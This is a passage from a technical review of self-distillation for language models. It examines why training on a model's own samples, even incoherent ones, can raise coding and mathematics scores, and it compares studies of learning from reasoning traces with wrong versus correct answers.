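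The closest comparison had the opposite result. In *Self-Verified Distillation*, Lee and Liang (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on its own unfiltered solutions to coding questions, and its scores fell on both LiveCodeBench v5 and v6. However, they sampled at a temperature of 0.8, which sharpens the distribution, while Zhang and colleagues used 1.6 for their 4-billion-parameter instruct model. So training on unchecked programs does not reliably help, but this experiment did not test the SSD settings.

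Hao, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Policy Distillation via Capability-Selective Subspace Projection*, compared SSD with plain retraining on a model's raw outputs. Their programming prompts came from MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and their mathematics prompts came from GSM8K, a set of school word problems. They trained only a small number of added weights instead of the whole model. The table gives accuracy in percent.

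| Model | MBPP: original | MBPP: plain | MBPP: SSD | GSM8K: original | GSM8K: plain | GSM8K: SSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 17.0 | 28.7 | 18.3 | 11.0 | 17.0 | 12.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 58.5 | 38.7 | 57.1 | 49.0 | 47.3 | 28.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 70.8 | 67.6 | 68.5 | 57.0 | 55.0 | 46.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 65.4 | 63.1 | 63.1 | 30.0 | 29.0 | 30.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28.4 | 38.0 | 31.4 | 39.0 | 26.0 | 32.0 |

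On MBPP, SSD slightly helped two models and slightly hurt three. On GSM8K, it badly hurt three of the five, including Qwen2.5-7B, which lost 21 points. When Hao and colleagues tested the trained models on a second dataset from the same field, SSD beat the original model in 8 of 15 cases, and plain retraining did so in 7.

Training models on their own raw outputs produced some of the largest changes. The smallest model got only 17% of the MBPP exercises right when it generated its training data, yet it reached 28.7% after training on the raw outputs. Qwen2.5-7B lost almost 20 points from the same kind of training. These changes are large for a procedure that should have little effect if the samples match the model's own distribution.

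Answer format may explain many of these numbers. In this study the original Qwen3-4B solved only 18% of the problems in SVAMP, a collection of elementary word problems. Zhang and colleagues measured 61.3% on AIME 2024, a far harder test, for what appears to be the same model. A model that scores this well on competition mathematics should be able to solve elementary problems, so the test setup was probably rejecting or cutting off correct answers. A change in score after training may therefore only mean that the model started presenting its answers differently. The study also used different prompts and a different training method, so the table is weak evidence against SSD on competitive programming. It is better evidence that the recipe does not automatically carry over to new tasks.

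Light, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Shockingly Simple Self-Retrospection Improves Agentic Models without RL*, tried SSD on agentic coding, in which a model reads files and runs commands in a real code repository before submitting a fix. They collected two attempts at each of 767 tasks from Qwen3.5-4B and trained it on all the attempts, including the failures. They sampled at temperature 1.0 and top-p 1.0, which left the model's distribution unchanged. Training on these samples should not systematically push the model in any direction, at least during the first pass over the data.

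The model nevertheless did a little better afterwards on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 repository tasks:

| Training method | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| None | 44.2% |
| SSD at temperature 1.0, no truncation | 47.0% |
| GRPO (reinforcement learning that rewards attempts for passing tests) | 48.0% |
| Training only on the model's written explanations of its attempts | 49.2% |

SSD's gain of 2.8 points amounts to 14 of the 500 tasks. This could be chance, since the standard error of a single score is about 2.2 points. Light and colleagues also found that the GRPO model fell from 48.0% to 46.0% between two checkpoints, a change almost as large as SSD's gain. GRPO's one-point lead over SSD is also weak evidence about whether rewarding correct attempts helped.

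If the gain is real, repeated training on the same attempts is one possible cause. The 767 tasks gave 1,534 attempts and each update used 256 of them, so about six updates were enough to use them all. Any further updates would have reused them.

Light and colleagues also used test results to choose the training tasks, keeping only those that the model had both passed and failed within three initial tries. This focuses training on tasks of middling difficulty, but it does not by itself favour successful attempts at a task over failed ones. Because they left out the temperature shift, their run works better as a control for SSD than as a replication of it. A second run on the same tasks, with samples drawn at a higher temperature and truncated, would provide the missing comparison.

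## Does distribution reshaping explain the code result?

Zhang and colleagues think SSD works by easing a conflict in how code is sampled. Some positions in a program allow only one token and others allow several, but the sampler uses the same temperature for all of them. They argue that training on samples drawn at shifted settings eases this conflict, and can do so even without correct programs. This explanation fits the standard recipe reasonably well. It is harder to reconcile with the stress test, in which most of the samples contained no code.

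### Locks and forks

A lock is a position where the syntax and the earlier code leave only one sensible continuation. After "if n ==", for example, the program needs a particular value. The model usually gives that value most of the probability, but it spreads a little over a long tail of other tokens, most of which would break the program. A fork is a position where several continuations could work. A function might begin with a loop, a recursive call or a new data structure, and each choice leads to a different solution.

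Suppose the model gives the right token at a lock a probability of 0.95 and gives fifty wrong tokens 0.001 each. At a fork, it gives its favourite approach 0.70 and three others 0.10 each. Temperature changes these figures as follows:

| | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lock: the right token | over 0.999 | 0.95 | 0.38 |
| Fork: each of the three less likely approaches | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.18 |

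If its most likely approach fails on a hard problem, the model has to sample a different one, which it rarely does at T = 0.5. At T = 2, it samples other approaches about half the time, but it also gets most locks wrong.

Truncation only partly solves this, because the sampler applies it after temperature scaling. At T = 1, a top-p threshold of 0.8 keeps only the right token at this lock, but at T = 2 it also keeps 34 of the wrong tokens. Zhang and colleagues call this the precision-exploration conflict. They predict that SSD will remove the tail at locks and leave the useful variety at forks.

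### How the training loss treats each position

At any position, let S be the set of tokens that survive the temperature and truncation used to draw the training samples, and let q be the probabilities with which the sampler draws them. Zhang and colleagues show that the ordinary cross-entropy loss at that position equals, apart from a constant,

−log K + (1 − T) × H(p) + T × KL(q ‖ p at temperature T)

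Here K is the total probability that the model in training gives to the tokens in S, and p is its distribution over those tokens alone, rescaled to sum to one. H is the Rényi entropy of order 1/T:

H(p) = log(Σ p(v)^(1/T)) / (1 − 1/T)

Like ordinary entropy, it grows as the probabilities become more even. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ and is zero when they are identical.

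The −log K term moves probability from the tail into S. It is 0.29 when S holds 75% of the probability and 0.01 when S holds 99%. The entropy term acts only within S. When T is above 1, its coefficient is negative, so lowering the loss spreads probability more evenly among the tokens in S. When T is below 1, lowering the loss concentrates probability on fewer of those tokens, and when T is 1, the entropy term disappears. The KL term ties the result to the original model's relative probabilities, which keeps the flattening from making all the tokens in S equally likely.

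At a lock, only one or two tokens survive, so there is almost nothing to flatten and nearly all the effect comes from the −log K term. At a fork, several tokens survive, and training evens out their probabilities while keeping the discarded tail out. The same rule has different effects at locks and forks because S depends on the position.

This also explains how a model can become more concentrated overall while gaining variety among the good options. Suppose 90% of the probability at a fork is in S, with an entropy of 0.8 nats among those tokens, and the other 10% is spread evenly over 1,000 tail tokens. The total entropy is 1.74 nats. If training raises the share in S to 99% and the entropy within S to 1.1 nats, the total falls to 1.21 nats because the tail now holds only 1% of the probability.

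If the right token falls outside S, training lowers its probability along with that of the unwanted tokens. The formula is a rearrangement of the cross-entropy loss, which is still lowest when the model reproduces q. It therefore describes where training leads, but whether that produces better programs depends on what locks and forks are like in real code.

### The toy model

Zhang and colleagues built a toy model with 16 tokens to show how the parts could work together. To succeed, a run must get through a starting choice, one fork and three locks, in that order. Any wrong token makes the run fail.

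At each lock, the right token has a probability of 0.75, the runner-up has 0.055, and 14 others share the rest. The toy draws its training samples at T = 0.9 with top-p at 0.85:

1. Raising each probability to the power 1/0.9 turns 0.75 into 0.726 and 0.055 into 0.040.
2. After rescaling over all 16 tokens, the right token has about 81%. That is below the 85% threshold, so the sampler keeps the runner-up as well, which brings the total to about 86%.
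3. The sampler drops the other 14 tokens and rescales. The right token ends up with 0.726 / (0.726 + 0.040), or 94.8%.

Without further truncation, the chance of passing all three locks rises from 42% to 85%.

The probabilities at the fork change less. The original model gives the right token a probability of 14.8% and the most likely token, which is wrong, 28%. After training, five tokens remain, with the right one at 16.9% and the most likely one at 34.4%. Because the training temperature is below 1, the probabilities of these five tokens are slightly less even than before, so any flattening has to come from decoding.

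The researchers then decoded both models with top-p at 0.80 and looked for the best temperature for each. The original model succeeds at most 8.32% of the time, at T = 0.64, and the trained model at most 13.77%, at T = 2.09. At T = 2.09, the trained model still gives the right token at a lock just over 80% probability, so top-p keeps only that token. The high temperature therefore affects only the other choices. The right token at the fork has a 22.9% probability, compared with 17.8% in the original model at its best setting, and the chance of a good starting choice rises from about 47% to 60%.

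In both of those places the model's favourite token is wrong, because the researchers designed the toy that way. Flattening a distribution helps only when the favourite is wrong, so hotter decoding will lower pass@1 if the favourite approach at real forks is usually right. The toy therefore shows that the mechanism can work, but not how often real programs meet its conditions. The gain also depends on the truncation threshold. It was 5.4 points at 0.80, the largest gain among the six thresholds the researchers tried, and 1.4 points at 0.90.

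Its probabilities also fit the explanation about locks less well than the researchers suggest. At the original model's best temperature, the right token at a lock has about 95% probability, so truncation already removes the wrong tokens at every lock. Wrong tokens only start to survive truncation at locks a little above T = 0.9. Raising the temperature first hurts decoding at the fork, where a fifth token passes the threshold and takes probability from the right one.

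### Measurements on the real model

Zhang and colleagues looked for the same changes in Qwen3-30B-Instruct by comparing its token probabilities on LiveCodeBench before and after SSD. After training, the most likely tokens held more of the total probability, leaving a smaller tail. At higher decoding temperatures, the original model usually still had only about one token left after truncation, while the trained model had several, and its probabilities spread out much more among them. This difference remained at positions where the two models gave similar total probability to their top 20 tokens.

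The loss formula predicts these changes for samples drawn at T = 1.6 with truncation, so they are good evidence that training reshaped the distribution as intended. They are weaker evidence that the reshaping caused the higher scores, because the measurements don't show which tokens would have led to working programs. The extra tokens at a supposed fork could be good alternatives or plausible mistakes.

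One test would be to change the original model's token distribution at only some positions. If removing the tail only where one token dominates recovered most of the gain, that would support the claim about locks. Flattening the distribution only where several tokens are likely would test the claim about forks.

### Could decoding alone do the same?

If SSD only reshapes probabilities, better decoding settings might achieve the same result without training. Zhang and colleagues tested the original models at different temperatures, keeping the recommended truncation (top-k 20 and top-p 0.8 for Qwen3-30B-Instruct). Qwen3-30B-Instruct's pass@1 stayed between 41.3% and 43.5%. The table compares the trained models with the original models' best scores from these tests.

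| Model | SSD's lead over the best untrained setting, pass@1 |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 11.8 points |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 5.8 points |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 2.2 points |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 1.1 points |

The instruct models' leads are too large to be noise, though the two thinking models' leads could be. The researchers conclude that SSD changes the model in ways that no decoding configuration can replicate, but their own mathematics gives a reason to doubt this.

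Applying one temperature after another is the same as applying their product once. The first temperature, T₁, turns each probability p into p^(1/T₁), and the second, T₂, turns that into

(p^(1/T₁))^(1/T₂) = p^(1/(T₁ × T₂))

The rescaling at each step does not change the ratios between token probabilities. In the earlier example, T = 2 turned 90% and 10% into 75% and 25%, and applying T = 0.5 to those would restore the original 90% and 10%.

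If a model trains on samples drawn at temperature T₁ without truncation and learns their distribution perfectly, decoding it at T₂ gives the same distribution as decoding the original model at T₁ × T₂. Zhang and colleagues concede that decoding alone can match SSD in this special case.

The stress test sampled this way at a temperature of 2.0, and its best score, 48.1%, came at a decoding temperature of 0.9. The product of the two temperatures is 1.8. If the fine-tuned model fit the sampling distribution perfectly, the original model decoded at T = 1.8, top-k 20 and top-p 0.95 should therefore get the same score, apart from sampling noise. Truncation at decoding does not change this, because the sampler truncates after applying the temperature, when the two models' probabilities are already identical.

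The researchers do not report that run. They plot the temperature sweep of the original model, but the text does not state its range, and the sweep used top-p 0.8 rather than 0.95. That difference could matter, because a fork with probabilities of 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 keeps two options at a threshold of 0.8 and all four at 0.95. The sweep is therefore a reasonable control for the headline result, where the trained model also used 0.8, but a poor one for the stress test.

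The researchers make a more general argument about the standard recipe, which truncates the training samples. They prove that any decoder using temperature, top-k and top-p once each, in any order, keeps some number of the original model's top-ranked tokens and raises their probabilities to one common power. Such a decoder therefore cannot keep the fifth-ranked token without the four above it, or flatten one part of a distribution while sharpening another. They argue that training does not have these limits.

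But if the trained model fitted its training samples perfectly, anyone could get the same output distribution from the original model without training, by applying the sampling settings and then the test settings at every position. The training target q keeps only the original model's top-ranked tokens and raises their probabilities to a common power. Decoding the trained model truncates q again and applies another power. For Qwen3-30B-Instruct, the two steps would be T = 1.6 with truncation, then T = 0.9 with truncation.

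The toy's trained model is a perfect fit by construction, so this two-step decoder would also reach 13.77% there. In the toy, truncating, raising the temperature, and then truncating again beats the original model, and training is one way to get that effect.

The real model need not fit perfectly. It saw one sample per prompt, so at most positions it had to generalise from a single draw, which could have made it better or worse than the two-step decoder. Running that decoder would show how much of the gain reshaping explains. A score near 55% would mean that reshaping explains nearly all of it, whereas a score near 43% would mean that training added something the theory leaves out.

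Fine-tuning can do things that changing the temperature cannot. Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, trained 12 models to draw random numbers from named probability distributions. They compared these with the original models at seven temperatures from 0.5 to 5, on kinds of distribution that were not in the training set. They measured error as the average distance between the model's numbers and the ones it should have produced, divided by the width of the target distribution. For Qwen3-14B, the error was 0.246 at T = 1 and 0.209 at T = 3 before fine-tuning, and 0.116 after fine-tuning on sampled answers.

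Even when the researchers picked the best temperature for each prompt after seeing the results, 10 of the 12 untrained models did worse than both of their fine-tuned versions. This is because temperature never changes the order of the tokens, so it cannot promote a number that the model wrongly ranks low. However, the training samples in this study came from the true distributions, which gave the models correct information about that order. SSD's samples come from the model itself and on average repeat its existing ranking, so the comparison does not show that SSD can correct a wrong ranking.

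### Does the account fit the stress test?

Without truncation, S is the whole vocabulary, so K is always 1 and the −log K term disappears. Only the flattening is left, and it acts on locks as well as forks. In the toy, sampling at T = 2 would cut the probability of the right token at a lock from 0.75 to about a third. Training towards that target should badly damage the model's ability to write code. Zhang and colleagues argue that truncation at decoding repairs the locks afterwards.

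Whether this can work depends on how certain the model is at real locks. The toy's locks are far too weak for it. At the hottest of the three temperatures the researchers illustrate, the toy's original model succeeds only 0.3% of the time. Locks in real code are probably much stronger. Take one where the right token has 0.9999 and 100 rivals have one in a million each, and assume a perfect fit:

| Setting | Right token before top-p | Right token after top-p |
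|---|---|---|
| Training samples: T = 2, no truncation | 90.9% | 90.9% |
| Trained model at T = 0.9, top-k 20, top-p 0.95 | 99.1% | 100% |
| Trained model at T = 1.1, same truncation | 96.6% | 100% |
| Trained model at T = 1.3, same truncation | 91.4% | 96.2% |

With a 9% chance of error at each lock, a training sample will usually break down within a few dozen locks. The trained model can still write clean code because truncation removes every rival up to about T = 1.1. At T = 1.3, errors return at a rate of nearly 4% per lock. These numbers are invented, but they match the pattern in the stress test, where scores held through T = 1.1 and were below the original model's at T = 1.3. This explains how a model can train on gibberish and still program well.

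It is harder to explain why the self-trained model programs better than the original. In this example, the original model at T = 0.7 also gets every lock right, so any improvement would have to come from more variety at forks. But if the fit were perfect, the original model could get the same variety by decoding at T = 1.8.

A separate experiment casts some doubt on this explanation. The researchers trained Qwen3-30B-Instruct at five sampling temperatures from 0.5 to 2.0, without truncation, and tested each version at decoding temperatures from 0.6 to 1.5. A simple curve based on the product of the two temperatures accounted for 75% of the variation in scores, which is good support for the idea that the temperatures multiply. But the curve peaked near a product of 1.2, which implies a best decoding temperature of 0.6 for a model trained at 2.0. In the stress test, the best decoding temperature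 was 0.9, and scores were similar from 0.8 to 1.1.

An incomplete fit could reconcile these results. If training had moved the model only as far as T = 1.33, decoding at 0.9 would give a product of 1.2. The temperature experiment also used fewer training steps than the stress test, so the two are not directly comparable. But if the true product was about 1.2, the stress test amounts to a mild temperature increase, and the untrained model gained very little from changes in temperature. Most of the 5.7 points would then have to come from the looser truncation, the selection of the best of 100 scores, or something else the model learned.

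Truncating the training samples did help in the same experiment. The best run sampled from only the top ten tokens at T = 2.0 and reached 49.7% when decoded at 1.1. It scored higher than every run without truncation, as one would expect if removing the tail during training matters. But it was only 1.6 points above the stress test's best score, and both figures are the highest from a search.

### What the model could have learned from bad samples

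The stress test's training loss was 11.29, close to the 11.9 of uniform guessing. If coherent tokens had an average loss of 1.5 and gibberish had the full 11.9, gibberish would make up roughly 94% of the training tokens. Raising the assumed loss for coherent tokens to 3 only lowers that share to 93%.

The coherent openings could still contain a lot of text, because bad samples tend to be long. The training sequences could hold 65,536 tokens, and 6% of that is about 3,900 tokens, enough for a complete worked solution. Across about 10,000 prompts, the coherent openings could add up to millions of tokens. About 37% of samples also had a code block, and the model could have learned something about how to lay out an answer even from the wrong programs among them.

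Format could matter here too. The prompts asked for a Python solution inside a code block, and the benchmark can only score code that can be extracted from the answer. If training made the model more likely to reason first, finish its answer and put the code in the right place, its score would rise without any change at locks or forks. Zhang and colleagues do not report the length of the test answers, or how many contained usable code, before and after the stress test, though they could easily collect those figures from answers they already have.

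The study of random numbers gives an example of how strongly fine-tuning can affect such habits. Baldelli and colleagues tested their models on 100 school mathematics problems and found that GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy had fallen from 62% to 3% after training on sampled numbers. They suggest that training on short answers without reasoning made models answer too briefly. The model is very unlikely to have lost the ability to do arithmetic. If training on a narrow format can cause a loss that large, it could plausibly cause a gain of a few points too.

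Even the gibberish may contain information about the model that produced it. *Ambient LLMs* (Daras, Papachristou et al., 2026) proves that a new model can recover the original distribution exactly from samples drawn at any finite temperature, given enough of them. For example, if the original model gives two tokens probabilities of 90% and 10%, samples drawn at T = 2 contain them in a ratio of 3 to 1, and squaring that ratio recovers the original 9 to 1. The paper's training loss makes this correction by applying the sampling temperature to the new model's probabilities before comparing them with the samples.

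They tried this with GPT-2, a small language model with 124 million parameters. They trained it on about 9 billion tokens of web text, sampled from it at high temperature, and trained a new model only on the samples. The new model wrote clean English even though the samples looked like gibberish. In a smaller test on Shakespeare, they compared their loss with ordinary cross-entropy. Results with both losses got worse as the sampling temperature moved away from 1, but much faster with ordinary cross-entropy.

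How the samples look is therefore a poor guide to how much a model can learn from them. But the new model recovers the old model's preferences, so a perfect recovery would give back the original model, with the same ability to program. SSD also trains with ordinary cross-entropy, which leaves the model flattened. Undoing a flattening at T = 2 would require decoding at 0.5. The stress test's best score came at 0.9, so simply recovering the original model cannot explain the result.

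Another result in the same paper may explain why the bad samples did so little harm. Daras and colleagues show that any two models become more alike as the temperature rises. At a given position, the KL divergence between them is at most

Δ² / (8T²)

where Δ is the range of the differences between their logits. Doubling the temperature cuts this limit to a quarter. At T = 2, the samples of a mediocre programmer are therefore harder to tell from those of a good one, and training on them does less to reinforce the mediocre one's particular mistakes.

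Daras and colleagues use this idea to protect models during ordinary fine-tuning. Most updates train the model on reference answers, and the rest pull its high-temperature predictions towards those of its earlier self. They fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B on about 21,500 instructions and measured the average relative change across eight benchmarks, compared with training on the reference answers alone:

| Model or method | Average relative change |
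|---|---|
| Original model, no fine-tuning | +9.0% |
| Label smoothing | −0.3% |
| Matching the earlier self at T = 1 | +17.0% |
| Matching the earlier self at T = 2.5 | +20.3% |

The first row shows that training on the reference answers alone made the model worse on average, so part of the benefit came from avoiding that damage. Label smoothing failed. It mixes in a uniform distribution, whereas matching the earlier self uses a flattened version of the model's own distribution. This suggests that the model's own distribution is useful and that flattening alone is not enough. But this model also learned from reference answers, which SSD never does.

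### The missing experiments

Four further training runs would narrow down the cause of the stress test's gain. Zhang and colleagues report none of them.

The most direct test would be to train one model on correct samples and another on wrong ones. The researchers could draw many samples per prompt at the same settings, then choose one correct and one wrong sample for each prompt. Both models need the same prompts, because otherwise the correct samples would come mostly from easy problems. If reshaping is the cause, both models should improve about equally. If the model trained on correct samples improved clearly more, that would mean correctness matters even though the standard recipe never checks it.

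Training only on the coherent openings would show whether they are enough to produce the gain. But cutting each sample just before it breaks down also removes the stray token that caused the breakdown, and this filtering could itself improve the model. Training only on the text after the breakdown avoids this problem. If that text alone improved the model, neither working code nor good formatting could be the reason.

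The last run would replace the samples with random tokens. These contain no information about the model's output distribution, so any gain would have to come from a general softening of its predictions or from the training procedure. The label smoothing result suggests that random tokens would not help, but that may not hold for a different model and task.

Before any of these, someone should decode the original model at T = 1.8 with top-k 20 and top-p 0.95, which requires no training. A score near 48% would mean that the gain in the stress test came from a better decoding setting rather than from training on gibberish.

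## Do reasoning traces with wrong answers teach as well as traces with right ones?

In the stress test on the code model, Zhang and colleagues mixed gibberish with coherent text, so it is unclear which the model learned from. Other researchers have trained models without the gibberish, on reasoning traces (written-out solutions ending in a final answer), and compared those with right answers to those with wrong ones. Models often learn almost as well from the traces with wrong answers. But in most of these studies a more capable model wrote the traces, and much of the work before a wrong answer can be sound.

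### A large comparison with a capable teacher

In *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-4B write 16 solutions to each of 3,000 mathematics problems. A program compared the final answers with reference answers and found 22,222 traces with correct answers and 25,778 with wrong ones. The researchers then trained four other models on each set separately. The table shows the models' average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks.

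| Model | Before training | Trained on wrong traces | Trained on correct traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 6.9% | 25.9% | 26.5% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 19.1% | 43.2% | 42.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.1% | 38.0% | 39.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 17.5% | 26.7% | 29.2% |

Across these models and two loss functions, wrong traces produced 94.7% of the gain from correct ones. The gap was also small with a teacher from another family, Gemma3-12B. Qwen3-4B-Base reached 38.4% when trained on Gemma's wrong traces and 38.5% when trained on its correct ones.

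The wrong set is 16% larger than the correct set. It also has a higher share of traces from hard problems, because a problem that the teacher always solves adds 16 traces to the correct set and none to the wrong one. Either difference could have improved the results of training on wrong traces, so the study may slightly understate the value of correct answers.

Qwen3-4B-Base solved 13.1% of the training problems before training and 34.6% afterwards, even though every answer it saw for them was wrong, so it did not simply memorise those answers. Yu and colleagues think that models learn behaviour from these traces, such as breaking a problem into parts and sustaining a long derivation, and apply it to knowledge they already have. In support, they trained Qwen3-8B-Base only on 444 problems that it could already solve in at least seven of eight attempts, and it improved about as much as it did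 with 3,000 random problems.

The pass@16 figures also suggest the models already had much of the ability they needed. After training on wrong traces, Qwen3-4B-Base's average accuracy more than doubled, but its pass@16 rose only from 62.8% to 69.5%. Longer answers cannot explain the accuracy gain, since average answer length grew by less than a tenth.

Distribution reshaping could explain part of the gain. The researchers tested every model on mathematics at a temperature of 1.0. If training on the teacher's traces made unlikely tokens even less likely, accuracy would rise whether or not the traces were correct. Testing the original models at a lower temperature would show how much of the gain came from reshaping. Reshaping probably doesn't explain all of it, because Qwen3-4B-Base also improved on general, science and coding tests at a temperature of 0.6. Its average on those tests rose from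 27.4% to 38.9% with wrong traces and to 37.3% with correct ones.

### Traces that the model wrote itself

The teacher in that study was a more fully trained model than its students, so the study did not test self-training. Chandra and colleagues tested it in an appendix. Three models each wrote solutions to problems from the MATH training set at a temperature of 0.8. The researchers trained each model separately on its own wrong solutions, its own correct solutions and human-written solutions. In each run, they tested the model on 500 other problems and recorded its best accuracy.

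| Model | Untrained | Untrained, four examples in the prompt | Own wrong traces | Own correct traces | Human solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 12% | 17% | 15% | 19% | 17% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13% | 19% | 20% | 23% | 19% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 53% | 35% | 54% | 55% | 56% |

All three models scored higher when trained on correct traces than on wrong ones, by between one and four points. With 500 test problems, each score has a standard error of about two points, so none of these differences is convincing on its own.

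Again, the correct and wrong traces covered different sets of problems. In 64 attempts per problem, Gemma-2-2B produced correct solutions to only 1,295 of the 7,500 problems, but wrong ones to 7,044. The researchers say they tried to equalise the number of examples or the amount of training in such cases. They could not equalise difficulty, and the correct traces came mostly from problems the model found easy.

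Training Llama on its own wrong traces raised its accuracy from 13% to 20%, but putting four worked examples in the prompt raised it to 19% without any training. Gemma did better with the four examples than with training on its own wrong traces. So the models may have learned little more from these traces than how to lay out a solution and state the answer.

A change in temperature cannot explain these gains, because the researchers tested the models with greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token. Training must have changed which token was most likely at some positions.

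Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hint Tuning*, also trained a model on its own traces, and they concluded that wrong ones are worth keeping. They wanted to shorten the reasoning of models such as Qwen3-4B-Thinking. The model wrote a trace for each of 1,000 difficult problems, and the researchers shortened many of the traces to the part that a non-thinking model needed to reach the correct answer. They therefore used reference answers even for the set they call unfiltered. In a side experiment, apparently with the same model, they compared all 1,000 traces with the 421 that had correct answers:

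| Training set | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.3% | 40.0% |
| 421 correct traces | 43.3% | 33.3% |
| All 1,000 traces | 50.0% | 53.3% |

The filtered set was less than half the size and had lost many of the model's long traces for hard problems. The scores are also very noisy. Both tests have 30 problems, and every score in the table is a multiple of 1/30, which suggests one attempt per problem. If so, the lead is two problems on AIME and six on HMMT.

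In their main results, Fan and colleagues averaged 16 attempts per problem. What appears to be the same method scored 59.4% on AIME and 32.7% on HMMT. The HMMT score is slightly lower than the score from training on the 421 correct traces, so the 20-point advantage on that test disappears. Both training sets also made the model much worse on AIME. This comparison is too weak to support keeping wrong traces.

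### Closeness to the model's own distribution

In their main experiments, Chandra and colleagues compared training on traces from Gemma-2-27B-IT, a much larger model, with training on correct solutions written by people. The table shows Gemma-2-2B's best accuracy after training on each set.

| Task | Human solutions | Wrong traces from the larger model | Correct traces from the larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
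| MATH (competition problems) | 17% | 19% | 23% |
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 29% | 40% | 38% |
| MBPP (short programs) | 22% | 26% | 29% |
| Countdown (number puzzles) | none | 16% | 36% |

The sets were equal in size on GSM8K (594 traces each), MBPP (354) and Countdown (7,131). MATH had 7,500 human solutions, 6,076 wrong traces and 5,809 correct ones. The sets did not always cover the same problems. On MBPP, for instance, the correct and wrong sets shared only 250.

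Training on wrong traces from a model worked better than training on correct solutions from people on all three tasks that had both. The researchers attribute this to the traces being closer to the student's own distribution, meaning that the student already assigns the text a higher probability. When training on MATH began, Gemma-2-2B had an average loss of 0.86 on the human solutions and about 0.58 on the larger model's traces. The idea is that the student can learn more from the reasoning if the wording is already familiar.

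In a test of this, the larger model reworded the human solutions without changing their logic. Training on the reworded versions raised Gemma-2-2B's accuracy on MATH from 17% to 20%. A 9-billion-parameter Gemma model improved from 30% to 37%, compared with the 34% it reached when trained on the larger model's own correct traces.

It is less clear that closeness caused these gains. Rewording lowered the text's perplexity (the exponential of the average loss per token) only from 3.996 to 3.873, a drop of about 0.03 in loss. Human and model-written solutions differed in loss by 0.28 at the start of training. The rewording also changed the format. In the published example, the reworded solution ends with the "final answer" sentence requested in the prompt, and the human original does not. Adding only that sentence to the human solutions would be an easy control.

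Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, provide further evidence that closeness to the model's own outputs helps. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B-Base on solutions from either a copy of the same model after reinforcement learning or the larger Qwen3-14B. On a set of general reasoning tasks, the fine-tuned model averaged 42.1 with the copy's solutions and 39.7 with the larger model's. An even mixture did slightly better than either, at 42.6, so the closest text was not necessarily the best.

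Closeness to the student's own outputs cannot explain the difference between wrong and correct traces from the same model, even if it explains some of the results with human solutions. On MATH, Gemma-2-2B's starting loss was nearly the same on wrong traces (0.58) as on correct ones (0.57), but its accuracy over five runs averaged 18.3% after training on wrong traces and 22.3% after training on correct ones. In self-training the student writes all the traces, so differences in closeness are likely to be small, and correctness and difficulty matter more.

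### Wrong answers after mostly right steps

The main rival explanation is that the wrong traces contain a lot of correct reasoning. One of Chandra and colleagues' examples asks how many ways a student can choose four of six courses, including English and at least one of algebra and geometry. A correct solution counts three ways with both algebra and geometry, three with only algebra and three with only geometry, for a total of nine.

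The larger Gemma model answered this problem once with 15 and once with 9. The wrong solution divided the problem into those three cases but counted six ways instead of three in two of them. The solution that reached 9 counted the first case three times and got the right total by luck. A filter that checks only the final answer would keep this second solution despite its bad method and discard the first, whose method was good.

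The researchers read ten wrong-answer traces and ten correct-answer traces from this model. Six of the wrong-answer traces had only minor problems, and four of the correct-answer traces had faulty reasoning. The samples are tiny, but they suggest that the two sets overlap considerably in reasoning quality.

Larger checks gave similar results. Hou and colleagues had language models label the intermediate steps of wrong-answer solutions, and concluded that most steps were correct. They found 3 errors in 200 labels from Qwen3-32B and 15 in 200 from a Qwen2.5 model, so the labels seem accurate enough to support that conclusion.

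They also tested whether such solutions are useful for training. The student was Qwen2.5-7B, and the solutions came from a copy of it trained with reinforcement learning. After training on about 39,000 correct solutions, the student scored slightly below that copy on general reasoning. Adding about 98,000 wrong solutions raised its score to 43.7, compared with 43.8 for the copy and 33.8 for the original model. But adding them also made the training set three and a half times as large.

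In a fairer test that kept the training set the same size, the researchers replaced about 10,000 of the wrong solutions with new correct ones, and the score fell from 43.7 to 43.4. Since this changed only about 7% of the training set, any benefit from correctness would have been hard to detect.

Yu and colleagues accept that many of their wrong traces are nearly correct, and that their conclusion applies mainly to local mistakes. In their main example, the teacher has to multiply a long chain of fractions:

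8/4 × 12/8 × 16/12 × … × 2008/2004

Almost everything cancels, leaving 2008/4, or 502. In the wrong trace, the model identifies the cancellation but starts counting at the second term instead of the first, and gets 503/2. The researchers classify the mistake as factual and the rest of the trace as behaviour. But the cancellation is correct mathematics and the main idea needed to solve the problem.

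The same ambiguity affects an earlier claim by Li and colleagues, whose paper *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (February 2025) is subtitled "structure, not content, is what matters". A good solution's structure includes correct decisions about what to do next, so it is hard to keep the structure of a trace while removing everything correct from it.

### What happens when the steps are wrong

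If correct steps are the useful part, making them wrong should reduce the benefit. Chandra and colleagues asked the larger Gemma model for solutions in which every step used invented formulas and bad reasoning. When asked how many lemons are needed for four gallons of lemonade, it multiplied by the square root of the number of lemons and later divided by a cube root. They mixed these solutions with correct ones in different proportions and trained Gemma-2-2B on each mixture.

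| Share of completely flawed traces | Starting loss | Accuracy on MATH |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.57 | 23% |
| 25% | 0.55 | 18% |
| 50% | 0.59 | 14% |
| 75% | 0.58 | 12% |
| 100% | 0.59 | 8% |

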